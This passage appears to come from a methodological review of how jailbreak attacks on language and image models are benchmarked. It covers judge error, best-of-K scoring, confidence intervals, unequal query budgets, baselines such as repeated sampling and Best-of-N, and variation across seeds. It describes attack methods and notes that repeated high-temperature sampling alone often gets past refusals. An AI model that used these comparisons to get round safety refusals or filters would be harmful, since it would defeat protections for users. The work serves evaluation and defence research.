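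It is also wrong for adaptive attacks such as SneakyPrompt, which use earlier responses to choose the next prompt. The chance of success may rise as the search finds more effective prompts, or stay near zero because the search gets stuck. Likewise, 500 steps of gradient optimisation revise one prompt 500 times, so they are not independent tries.

The formula therefore can't convert an adaptive attack's result at one budget into its result at another. Experimenters have to record how many base prompts have succeeded after each number of attempts, then compare attacks at the same number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that even then, two attacks with equal numbers of responses may need very different amounts of computation.

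### Errors by the judge

So far the judge has been perfect. For a real judge, let α be the true success rate, meaning the share of outputs that meet the success criterion. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it labels as successes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. Real successes make up a fraction α of the outputs and failures make up the other 1 − α, so on average

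reported ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

If a judge has the same error rates for two attacks, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true gap of 20 points would shrink to 16. The stronger attack would still have the higher reported success rate on average, as long as the judge is better than guessing.

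This protection disappears when the error rates differ. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that are equally safe, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures determine everything else in this table:

| Per 100 outputs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge catches | 38 (TPR 76%) | 45 (TPR 90%) |
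| Failures that the judge labels as successes | 8 (FPR 16%) | 15 (FPR 30%) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but on System A it mostly counts successes as failures, and on System B it mostly counts failures as successes. Overall accuracy does not show this difference. It can arise in practice if one model refuses requests in an unusual way that the judge misreads, or if one attack tends to produce confused answers that look harmful. Using the same judge throughout therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison.

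Experimenters who know the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts it to language-model judges and estimates their error rates from human-labelled responses. The correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for System A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for System B, which removes the false gap between them.

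Estimating error rates from human labels on one system and reusing them for another saves money, but it can make the comparison less accurate. Applying System A's error rates to System B gives a corrected success rate of (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%. This widens the gap between two equally safe systems from 14 points without correction to 23 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this problem in ordinary question answering. Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any mismatch in error rates, especially for poor judges. On one set of exam questions, using a shared correction identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. A fair correction for jailbreak results would need labelled responses from every attack and target compared, unless experimenters had shown that the judge's error rates were stable across them.

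Best-of-K scoring makes false positives more damaging, because the judge gets K chances to make one. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of failures as successes, and its errors are independent, an attack that never succeeds would score 2% with one output per prompt and about 87% (1 − 0.98^100) with 100. Nguyen and colleagues give a milder example, in which a 1% false-positive rate and 50 outputs produce a rate of 39.5%.

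Real errors are probably less independent than this. A judge may misread the same kind of answer every time, which would concentrate its mistakes on a few prompts and make the inflated rate lower. A low error rate on single outputs is still poor evidence that a judge is suitable for best-of-100 scoring. A more relevant check would be to have people read the outputs that made each base prompt count as a success.

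### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge and matching conditions, a result depends on which prompts happened to be in the test. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is √(r(1 − r)/n) for a success rate r on n independent prompts. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of r. If experimenters repeated the test many times with new sets of prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

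Nguyen and colleagues measured a 64% success rate for one attack on 50 prompts. The standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36/50), or 6.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 77%. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many prompts. Nguyen and colleagues didn't claim that the differences between their attacks were statistically significant.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula works badly for small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when the success rate is at or near 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds on all 50 prompts, the formula gives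 a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the true success rate is known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 93% to 100%.

Similar prompts provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that supervise AI models, uses one dataset in which every attack is a variation on one of ten harmful requests. The variance of the result is about 53 times what it would be if the prompts were independent, so the correct interval is about seven times as wide. An attack paper that tests 500 rewritings of ten requests has much the same problem.

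Such calculations are rare in this field. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 papers on the safety of language models. Only 10% used statistical methods to analyse the success rate further, and fewer still used methods that account for its variability.

### Testing two attacks on the same prompts

Suppose attack A succeeds on 32 of 50 prompts and attack B on 25, a gap of 14 percentage points. If the experimenters had used a separate set of prompts for each attack, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would be about ±19 points, so the result would be inconclusive. But attack papers generally run every method on the same prompts, some of which are easy for all attacks and some hard. A *paired* test compares the attacks prompt by prompt, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

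McNemar's test, a standard paired test for yes-or-no outcomes, looks only at the prompts on which the two attacks disagree. The same headline rates can come from very different disagreements:

| | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Chance of a split at least this uneven if A and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds wherever B does | 7 prompts | 0 prompts | 1.6% |
| Each attack has its own strengths | 16 prompts | 9 prompts | 23% |

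The top row is fairly good evidence that A is stronger, but the bottom row is weak evidence. A reader can't tell which case applies from the two percentages alone, so a paired test requires the outcome for each prompt.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) applies this test to variants of the same attack on 100 prompts. In one case, success against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 52% to 28%. The paired test gave a probability of 3 in a million that such an uneven split would occur by chance, while an unpaired test on the same percentages would give about 5 in 10,000. Both results are convincing, but with a smaller gap or fewer prompts, the paired test could detect a difference that an unpaired test would miss.

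Similar prompts are still a problem in paired comparisons. When the *BELLS-O* evaluation accounted for prompts that shared a base request, two of ten differences between jailbreak detectors were no longer significant. Testing many pairs of methods is also still risky, because at the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 comparisons between equally good methods will look significant by chance. *BELLS-O* therefore uses a stricter threshold when it compares several systems.

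### Variation between prompts and between runs

Many papers repeat an experiment with several random seeds and report the spread of the results as an error bar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) explains that this can mislead because repeating a test on the same prompts measures only the variation between runs, which comes from the model making new random choices each time. Results also vary between sets of prompts, because another equally reasonable set could have been easier or harder. An attack that always succeeds on the same 32 of 50 prompts has no variation between runs, but its 64% success rate still has an uncertainty of ±13 points as an estimate for other requests.

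Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the relationship for a test with n prompts and K runs of each:

variance of the average score = (variance between prompts + variance between runs / K) / n

Adding runs reduces only one of the two terms, while adding prompts reduces both. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Using two runs per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and using four cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

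Counting every run as a new prompt is also a mistake. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreaks, calculates its intervals from 5,000 observations, which are 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. If each prompt gave the same outcome with every seed, there would be only 1,000 independent observations, and the interval should be about 2.2 times as wide. For a rate near 50%, that is roughly ±3 points instead of ±1.4. The difference is small in absolute terms because there are so many prompts, but the same mistake with 50 prompts would be much more serious. Miller's solution is to average the runs for each prompt and then calculate the standard error across prompts.

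Repeated runs are still valuable, especially for paired comparisons. Wang estimates that on a test of 164 programming questions, two models typically need to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing or repeated runs. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. For an attack, each run has to repeat the whole search, because drawing more outputs from a finished prompt doesn't show how often a new search would find a working prompt.

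Setting the temperature to zero also removes most variation between runs, but Miller advises against doing so for this purpose because it changes the behaviour of the model under test and can increase the variation between prompts.

### When finding a failure is enough

Red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, do not need this theory if they only want to show that the system can fail, because one genuine failure proves it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and note that Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative method that can precede quantitative tests.

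A judge too inaccurate for a best-of-100 comparison does little harm here, because a person can discard its false alarms. At a 2% false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag about two of every 100 worthless outputs. Testers still need a success criterion that defines what the system must not produce before they can call a picture a failure.

The reply doesn't hold when testers search for a successful attack and find none. If 100 independent attempts on a prompt all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could be as high as 3%, and at that rate another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. An adaptive attacker might need fewer attempts.

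A drop in the number of failures found doesn't by itself show progress. If testers find 30 failures before a safety update and 10 after it, the system may have become safer, or the testers may have spent a third as much time testing it.

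## Experiments on baselines and search budgets

A mismatch between two attacks matters only if it changes the result. Changing the baseline or the search budget and rerunning the comparison tests this directly.

### One output against 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, which attacks a language model by varying its decoding settings, such as temperature, without changing the prompt. These settings control how the model picks each word. They compared the attack on Llama 2 13B Chat with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradient optimisation to find text to add to the prompt. The same judge scored both attacks, and found that Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of base prompts and GCG on 31%. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective.

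Chouldechova and colleagues worked out how many responses each figure was based on. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 optimisation steps and drew a single response. The 89% for their own attack is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 31% for GCG is a single-response rate.

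This doesn't show that GCG is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test but didn't run it. The test would take 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produces as it runs and count a success if any of the 392 works.

One experiment tested whether the decoding settings make the model more vulnerable or whether the extra attempts explain the attack's success. It used the same 100 prompts and drew 49 responses per prompt under each setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot success rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

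At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough to raise the best-of-49 success rate. The settings therefore matter mostly because they make repeated attempts more useful. The pattern was less clear on the smaller 7B model, where the one-shot success rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

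The analysis assumes the judge is correct. Very high temperatures tend to produce garbled text that a judge may misclassify as a success, so judge errors may explain part of the increase.

### Asking again without an attack

Extra attempts can greatly raise the success rate, so an attack with 50 attempts per prompt needs a baseline with 50 attempts too. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models. They counted an attack as successful if any of roughly 50 attempts worked, but submitted the unmodified prompts only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unmodified prompts succeeded 31% of the time and the best attack 88%.

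Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the same 160 prompts, unmodified, at temperature 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. Most of the 17 attacks had scored below 60% on this model. With these extra attempts at the unmodified prompts, the best attack's lead over using no attack shrank from 57 points to 5.

The last 5 points mean little, because the two studies used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses but didn't check. Even a small disagreement could matter, because best-of-50 scoring magnifies a judge's false positives. It is also unclear which model was tested, since the main text names the 7B model but the appendix mentions only the 13B model for these prompts. The experiment therefore shows that a single attempt is far too weak a baseline for an attack that gets 50 attempts, but it can't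 show that asking again is as good as the best attack.

A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. They sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% according to all three of their judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% according to a rule that looks for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model following written criteria.

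The 100% is inflated because the rule counts any response without a refusal phrase, including incoherent ones. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated the true figure at about 42%. That is still a large increase from zero, and it is higher than the score of any of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tried on this model. The best of those attacks reached 30%, as scored by the language-model judge. They had between one and 25 responses per request, so this comparison is also unequal, this time in favor of the baseline.

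Nguyen and colleagues recommend submitting the unmodified request both once and as many times as the attack is allowed, to separate the effect of changing the prompt from the effect of retrying. They also recommend keeping the result for each request so readers can see which ones needed an attack.

### A ranking that reversed

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna-7B, another open language model. One attack, DeepInception, uses a fixed template to put the request into a fictional scene. The other, which they call rewriting, rephrases the request over several rounds.

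| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 1 response | Up to 25 responses, from five searches |
| Original ASR | 32% | 64% |
| Revised budget | 5 responses | Up to 5 responses, from one search |
| Revised ASR | 66% | 16% |

Rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50 points. Each gap is more than three standard errors, so the choice of the 50 requests is unlikely to explain the reversal. However, Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once and don't claim statistical significance.

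Extra attempts could account for most of the improvement. If one rewriting search succeeds on 16% of requests, five independent searches would succeed on at most 58% on average, and the observed 64% is within sampling error of that. Five attempts with DeepInception could raise its success rate from 32% to as much as 85%, and the observed rate was 66%.

Nguyen and colleagues cut both the number of searches and the number of responses for rewriting, so the experiment can't show which cut caused its fall. A search that starts badly may stay stuck, so losing four fresh starts could hurt more than losing 20 responses. They could have separated the two effects by running five searches of one round each, which also gives five responses. The revised budgets also aren't fully equal, because rewriting uses the target model to rephrase the request and check for refusals, and those calls don't count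 towards its five responses.

### Random changes as a baseline

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N, an attack by Hughes and colleagues, as a tougher baseline than plain repetition. Best-of-N makes a new random change to the prompt before each attempt. It doesn't use a helper model, gradients or earlier responses, so a more elaborate attack should beat it.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested Best-of-N and ten other attacks on 200 requests, with the same limit on *target calls*, or responses drawn from the target model. It recorded the success rate after every call up to 100. One of the attacks, TAP, uses a helper model to explore many rewritings in a branching search. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but after 100 calls Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

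TAP's early lead is too large to be chance, but Best-of-N's later lead is only nine requests out of 200. Without the outcome for each request, a reader can't tell whether that gap is due to chance. The safer conclusion is that TAP's advantage had disappeared by 100 calls.

The full results cover five targets: two Llama models, two open models from OpenAI and GPT-4o. This table gives five of the eleven attacks:

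| Attack | How it works | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Average over five targets | Mean target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Helper model rewrites | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | Eight fixed templates | 95.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% | At most 8 |
| Best-of-N | Random changes | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | Helper model rewrites | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | Helper model rewrites | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |

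On average, Best-of-N beat six of the seven attacks that use a helper model, including TAP. But its lead over TAP came from the two open OpenAI models, and on GPT-4o it trailed TAP by more than 30 points. How strong a baseline Best-of-N appears to be therefore depends on which of these models a paper tests.

He and colleagues used the same helper model, the fairly small Qwen2.5-7B, for every attack that needs one. This stops an attack from winning because of a better helper, but it may hold back methods designed around a stronger one. They repeated the tests with a second helper of similar size, so the results can't show whether those methods would do better with a stronger helper.

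When attacks have equal query budgets, differences in their results can reveal differences between the methods. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares two versions of Best-of-N, one that changes individual characters and one that uses computer code, against the same defence on Llama 3.1 8B. Going from one query to 100 raised the code version's success rate by 62.3 points, from 4.7% to 67.0%, but raised the character version's by only 3.0 points. Since both had the same 100 queries, the paper's supplementary material attributes the difference to how each version used them. Best-of-N can therefore be a misleading baseline, because a defence can make the usual character version look weak while a closely related version still works.

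### Images that need no attack

Image models have the same baseline problem even with very few attempts. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,432 risky prompts in 14 categories, from violence to copied logos. They ran the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any attack, generated two images per prompt and counted a success if a detector found the risky content in at least one.

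| Filter | What it examines | Success without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.0% |
| Detector for sexual images | Image | 66.2% |
| Q16, a detector for inappropriate images | Image | 51.0% |
| Text classifier | Prompt | 17.0% |
| Keyword list | Prompt | 11.9% |
| All four together | Both | 8.9% |

An attack with a 70% success rate would improve on the unmodified prompts by about 4 points against the detector for sexual images and by 58 points against the keyword list. Zhang and colleagues also tested five attacks and found higher success rates against the image filters than the text filters. They concluded that image filters are more susceptible to jailbreaking, but part of that difference existed before any attack. Their charts show the no-attack rate alongside each attack, so readers can subtract it.

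Besides weak filters, one cause of the high baseline is a mismatch between filters and prompts. The detector for sexual images cut success on explicit pornography from 97.6% to 17.2%, but success on logos stayed at 73.7%, the same as without a filter. The detector wasn't designed to catch logos, but the average success rate against it includes them.

The second cause is that Zhang and colleagues removed prompts that failed to produce the intended content on two newer image models, so the remaining prompts work unusually well. This makes the set good for testing filters, but its no-attack rates won't carry over to other prompt sets. The keyword list also has an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues built it to cover the categories in their benchmark.

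### Success plotted against budget

A *success-against-budget curve* shows the share of base prompts that have succeeded after each number of queries.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, plot success rate against the query limit for OptJail, an attack in which a language model rewrites prompts for an image generator. On SneakyPrompt's 200 unsafe prompts, OptJail succeeded on 63% with a limit of 5 queries per prompt, 78% with 10 and 99% with 50. Although the average was 8.5 queries, about a fifth of the prompts needed more than 10.

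The paper's main comparison uses the 99% figure for OptJail. Against the same modern text filter, which is based on a language model, it lists 73.5% for JailFuzzer and 8.9% for SneakyPrompt. The comparison table gives no query limits, and the paper plots no curves for the other methods. OptJail passes 73.5% between 5 and 10 queries, so its lead over JailFuzzer could be large, small or negative at an equal budget. The gap to SneakyPrompt is much harder to attribute to unequal budgets, since Chen and colleagues say that SneakyPrompt failed against this filter after 50 iterations.

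Five of the baselines produce fixed prompts without querying the filter, so extra queries wouldn't help them. One of these, I2P, is a separate collection of prompts rather than an attack on the same ones. Its prompts passed the language-model filter 84.5% of the time, but Zhang and colleagues found that only 32% of the images generated from I2P were risky, so many of its prompts may pass because there is little to block. The table also has no row for the unmodified prompts, even though OptJail first checks whether the prompt already passes and stops if it does.

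Chen and colleagues include a useful control in their ablation study, which removes parts of the attack one at a time. When the helper model repeatedly rewrote prompts without feedback from the filter, averaging 22.4 queries, its success rate was only slightly above the 29.5% it achieved with a fixed instruction. Adding the filter's feedback raised the success rate to 91.5%. This is good evidence that OptJail gains more from feedback than from extra attempts.

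*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports success rates for a new attack, JSB, and three rivals at limits of 5, 10, 20 and 40 queries. On five open language models, JSB averaged 84.4% with 10 queries, against 72.6% for TAP. Raising JSB's limit to 40 added only 2.4 points. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a harder target, JSB's success rate rose from 14% with 5 queries to 31% with 40, while TAP reached 25% with 40. Unequal budgets are therefore likely to distort results most on well-defended models, where more queries can still make an attack succeed on many more prompts.

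### What equal query counts leave unequal

Attacks with equal query counts can require very different amounts of computation, most clearly when they use gradient optimisation. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GCG ran for 250 steps and considered 512 candidate changes at each step, or 128,000 per request. Yet GCG appears in the comparison as a one-response attack.

Giving every method the same number of steps doesn't make their search budgets comparable. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) allows each method 300 optimisation steps, but among its baselines, GCG evaluates 512 candidates per step and COLD-Attack uses a batch of 8. The methods also do different calculations within a step, so multiplying steps by candidates wouldn't give comparable totals either.

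Counting only target calls also leaves out an attack's calls to helper models. ReNeLLM looks very efficient in He and colleagues' results, at 3.9 target calls per request, but before each of those calls it may have its helper generate several rewritings until one passes an internal check. PAIR needs more target calls but far fewer helper calls. No attack with a helper was the most efficient in both target and helper calls at every success rate that He and colleagues examined.

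Papers count queries differently. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports an average of 7.9 queries per successful jailbreak for its own attack, 26.4 for TAP and 35.3 for PAIR. The totals for TAP and PAIR include calls to their helper models. The total for the new attack includes calls that repair badly formatted output but not calls to its judges. All three averages cover only successful jailbreaks, whereas He and colleagues also count the calls that an attack spends on requests where it fails. Their figure of 40.3 for TAP is therefore not directly comparable with the 26.4 in *Break Me If You Can*.

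An attacker can also do the work in advance or on a different model. *InfoFlood* (2025) compares its attack with GCG by optimising GCG's prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and then submitting them to other models. The optimisation uses no queries to those target models, but GCG also gets no feedback from them. In the same comparison, PAIR runs 20 searches in parallel and another baseline gets 10 trials. OptJail's component for image filters trains for 5,000 rounds on separate prompts before the attack begins, and a count of queries per base prompt excludes those rounds.

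Results also depend on when an attack stops. Some attacks stop when their own scorer reports a success. If the scorer is wrong, the attack leaves its remaining queries unused and the final judge records a failure. An attack that stops only when the final judge reports a success avoids this problem, and it may also adapt to what that judge accepts. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a similar overlap in their study, where the same language model helped run two of the attacks and served as one of the three judges. The study by He and colleagues avoids part of the problem by applying the final judge to every response.

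Finally, one query can return more information than another. OptJail uses the written reasons that some filters give when they reject a prompt, while SneakyPrompt was designed to work with little more than whether a prompt passed and what image came back. After 50 queries, OptJail has received much more information about the filter. That is a legitimate strength if real services give reasons, but it doesn't help against a service that rejects prompts without explanation.

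Some researchers add up all the computation by the target, helper and judge instead. He et al. object that outsiders can't calculate this for a closed commercial model. A single total also hides the added risk of calls to the target, each of which could hit a usage limit or get the attacker's account suspended. He et al. therefore match the number of target calls across attacks and report helper calls separately. This suits a comparison of attacks on commercial services, but it is of little use for attackers who run the target on their own hardware, where those limits and suspensions don't apply.

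*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which rebuilds attacks from their papers, keeps each attack's published budget because a uniform limit might force a method to work in a way its inventors never intended. It plots success against the average number of tokens per query. Keeping the published budgets is sensible for checking whether a published result holds up. But a single point per attack isn't enough to decide which attack is stronger, because it doesn't show how an attack that uses few tokens would do with more resources.

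### Rivals at their default settings

Equal search budgets don't make a comparison much fairer if only one attack has good settings. Baselines often run at their default settings, as three did in SneakyPrompt's evaluation. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* also keeps its baselines' released defaults, with a few changes made mainly to equalise the budget. *InfoFlood* uses recommended settings and calls them "optimal conditions", although settings that are best for one model may be poor for another.

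*TRAP* (2026) is more explicit. It runs its rivals with their published settings, without retuning them for each target, and states that the main comparison doesn't equalise query budgets. It also uses the same settings for its own attack on every target, which is fairer than retuning for each. But those settings were chosen while the attack was being developed, and the rivals' settings date from work on older models. One rival, FlipAttack, scored between 0% and 1% on all seven targets. This may be because newer models resist it or because the old settings no longer suit them, and the table doesn't show which.

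*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) selects settings on prompts that it doesn't use for testing, which removes one source of bias. It also drops test prompts on which the model already fails without an attack. However, it chooses the settings that give the new method the most successful attacks per unit of time, so they may still favor that method over a rival that uses the same settings.

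*TamperBench* (2026) comes closest to treating all attacks equally. For every combination of model and attack, a search program tries 40 sets of settings and looks for the one that produces the most harmful answers while keeping the model useful. The ranges of settings start from those in the original papers and extend beyond them, for example to longer training. *TamperBench* mainly studies attacks that retrain a model to remove its safeguards, rather than attacks through prompts, but the same procedure would work for both.

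Giving each attack 40 tuning trials equalizes effort, but not necessarily the quality of the tuning. Forty trials are enough to search two settings thoroughly, but an attack with ten may remain far from its best. Tuning a query-based attack on a paid service would also be expensive, since 40 trials with 100 prompts and up to 50 queries per prompt could take 200,000 queries. A fair account of the budget would have to include the queries that the inventors spent developing their own attack.

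None of these papers compares the same rival attack with default settings and after tuning while keeping everything else unchanged. The size of the bias from unequal tuning is therefore unknown, though the bias is plausible and its direction is fairly predictable. A new attack that leads by 50 points would probably still lead after some tuning of its rivals, but a 5-point lead over rivals with default settings is weak evidence that the new attack is better.

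## Experiments on hyperparameters and random seeds

Two attacks with equal budgets can still score differently because of their hyperparameters, the temperatures of the target and the judge, or the random seed. Many papers report only one combination. Rerunning an attack with others shows how much its success rate depends on these settings.

### Ten verdicts instead of one

*The Great Pretender*, a study from Qualcomm, starts from the common experience of rerunning a published attack and finding that its successful prompts work only about half the time. It tests four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The attacks are Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which leads a model towards a forbidden answer over several turns. Two sizes of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, serve as judges. The main results cover 11 combinations of attack, target and judge, with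 five seeds each.

The study's metric, Consistency for Attack Success, counts a jailbreak only if the judge returns a verdict of "harmful" k times in a row. With k = 1, it is the ordinary success rate. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across the 11 combinations. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

If the judge labels a response harmful with probability q, the response passes all k verdicts with probability q^k. A borderline response with q = 0.5 has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten. This rule has the opposite effect to best-of-K, where each extra try makes success more likely.

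Either the target or the judge could cause the drop, since both sample their outputs randomly. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, the drop disappeared, and ten verdicts gave the same success rate as one. If the target had generated a new response each time, some responses would still have differed, so the judge must have rated the same response ten times.

The abstract, by contrast, describes a drop of up to 30 points when a prompt "needs to succeed on more than one attempt," which sounds as if the target answers the prompt again. The results section attributes the whole drop to the judge and gives 24 points as the maximum. There, 30 points is the largest gain from the study's remedy, which makes the attack keep searching until a candidate passes ten verdicts in a row. The abstract also omits the judge's temperature, the setting with the largest effect. Raising it from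 0 to 1 lowered success rates by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop was Crescendo's, from 86% to 32%, under the ten-verdict rule.

*The Great Pretender* calls the one-verdict rate biased upward and recommends more than five verdicts. But a stricter rule isn't necessarily more accurate. If a judge recognises a truly harmful response 95% of the time, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row would reject 40% of such responses. A majority vote would reduce the noise without rejecting so many real successes. A judge at temperature zero also avoids most of the noise, although it may make the same mistake every time.

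The remedy raised success under the ten-verdict rule by 12 to 30 points. But if the same judge guides the search and scores the result, the search may just be finding responses that this judge consistently flags, whether or not they are harmful.

### How many prompts?

The confidence intervals in *The Great Pretender* assume 1,000 prompts with five seeds each, but its results section refers to a "10-prompt evaluation set" in which one changed outcome is worth 10 points. The four success rates quoted above are all multiples of 2%, which fits ten prompts with five seeds each, or 50 runs. If the set has only ten prompts, the published intervals are far too narrow. For example, eight successes on ten prompts give a 95% Wilson interval from 49% to 94%.

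The small prompt set also limits the main result. A response that passes ten verdicts has also passed the first, so a higher k can only lower the success rate or leave it unchanged. The experiment therefore adds only the size of any drop, which ten prompts are too few to estimate well.

The spread between seeds is also hard to interpret without the number of prompts. For most combinations, the best and worst of the five seeds differed by at most 20 points, or two prompts out of ten, but for Best-of-N with the larger judge and ten verdicts, they differed by 50 points. If each prompt had a 50% chance of success, the best and worst of five runs would differ by about 37 points on average with ten prompts and about 12 points with 100.

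### Larger tests of randomness

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, without any attack. It ran each request 20 times per model, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, and had a language model label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

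Changing only the seed altered the label for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Small differences in how GPUs do arithmetic can change the output even at temperature 0. The judge also adds noise, and for one model it alone caused at least nine of the 81 label changes at temperature 0.

Commercial models' outputs also vary between runs at temperature zero. *The Great Pretender* sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Anthropic models at that setting. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

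A changed label doesn't always change the success rate, because some of the changes Larsen found are between a refusal and a partial answer, and changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the label from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.

The choice of requests matters more than these averages suggest. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the gap is very wide. Results are likely to vary more between runs in an attack paper that includes many copyright requests.

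Responses to the same jailbreak prompt can receive very different scores. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) applied 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten responses to each resulting prompt at temperature 0.6. A judge scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). Most prompts got the same score all ten times, but nearly one in five had scores ranging from 0 to 1, and about a quarter had a range of at least 0.75.

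A prompt can have the maximum range even if it rarely works, because one full success among refusals is enough. A prompt that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten responses, so the fifth of prompts with the maximum range need not succeed about half the time. The range also combines randomness in the target with any in the judge. Angell and colleagues summarise each prompt by its average score, which describes a typical response, and its highest score, which is a best-of-ten result.

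### Five seeds for two attacks

*SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the gap between two attacks changes with the random seed. It compares GCG, which puts all its added text at the end of the prompt, with a version that spreads the text through the prompt, and runs each with five seeds. The target was probably Llama 2 7B, since the figures for seed 42 match that model's results elsewhere in the paper. The main tests use 50 prompts.

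| Seed | SlotGCG, checked by people | GCG, checked by people | Gap | SlotGCG, GPT-4 as judge | GCG, GPT-4 as judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 44% | 38 | 98% | 76% | 22 |
| 1 | 70% | 46% | 24 | 94% | 78% | 16 |
| 2 | 86% | 68% | 18 | 96% | 82% | 14 |
| 3 | 84% | 62% | 22 | 94% | 74% | 20 |
| 42 (used in the paper) | 82% | 52% | 30 | 96% | 66% | 30 |

SlotGCG beat GCG with every seed, and its worst human-checked result is higher than GCG's best. The size of its lead is much less certain, ranging from 18 to 38 points with an average of 26. With GPT-4 as the judge, the seed used in the paper, 42, gives the lowest result for GCG and the largest lead for SlotGCG. This is probably a coincidence, since 42 is a common default in programming, but a reader who saw only that seed would expect a lead of 30 points instead of the average of 20.

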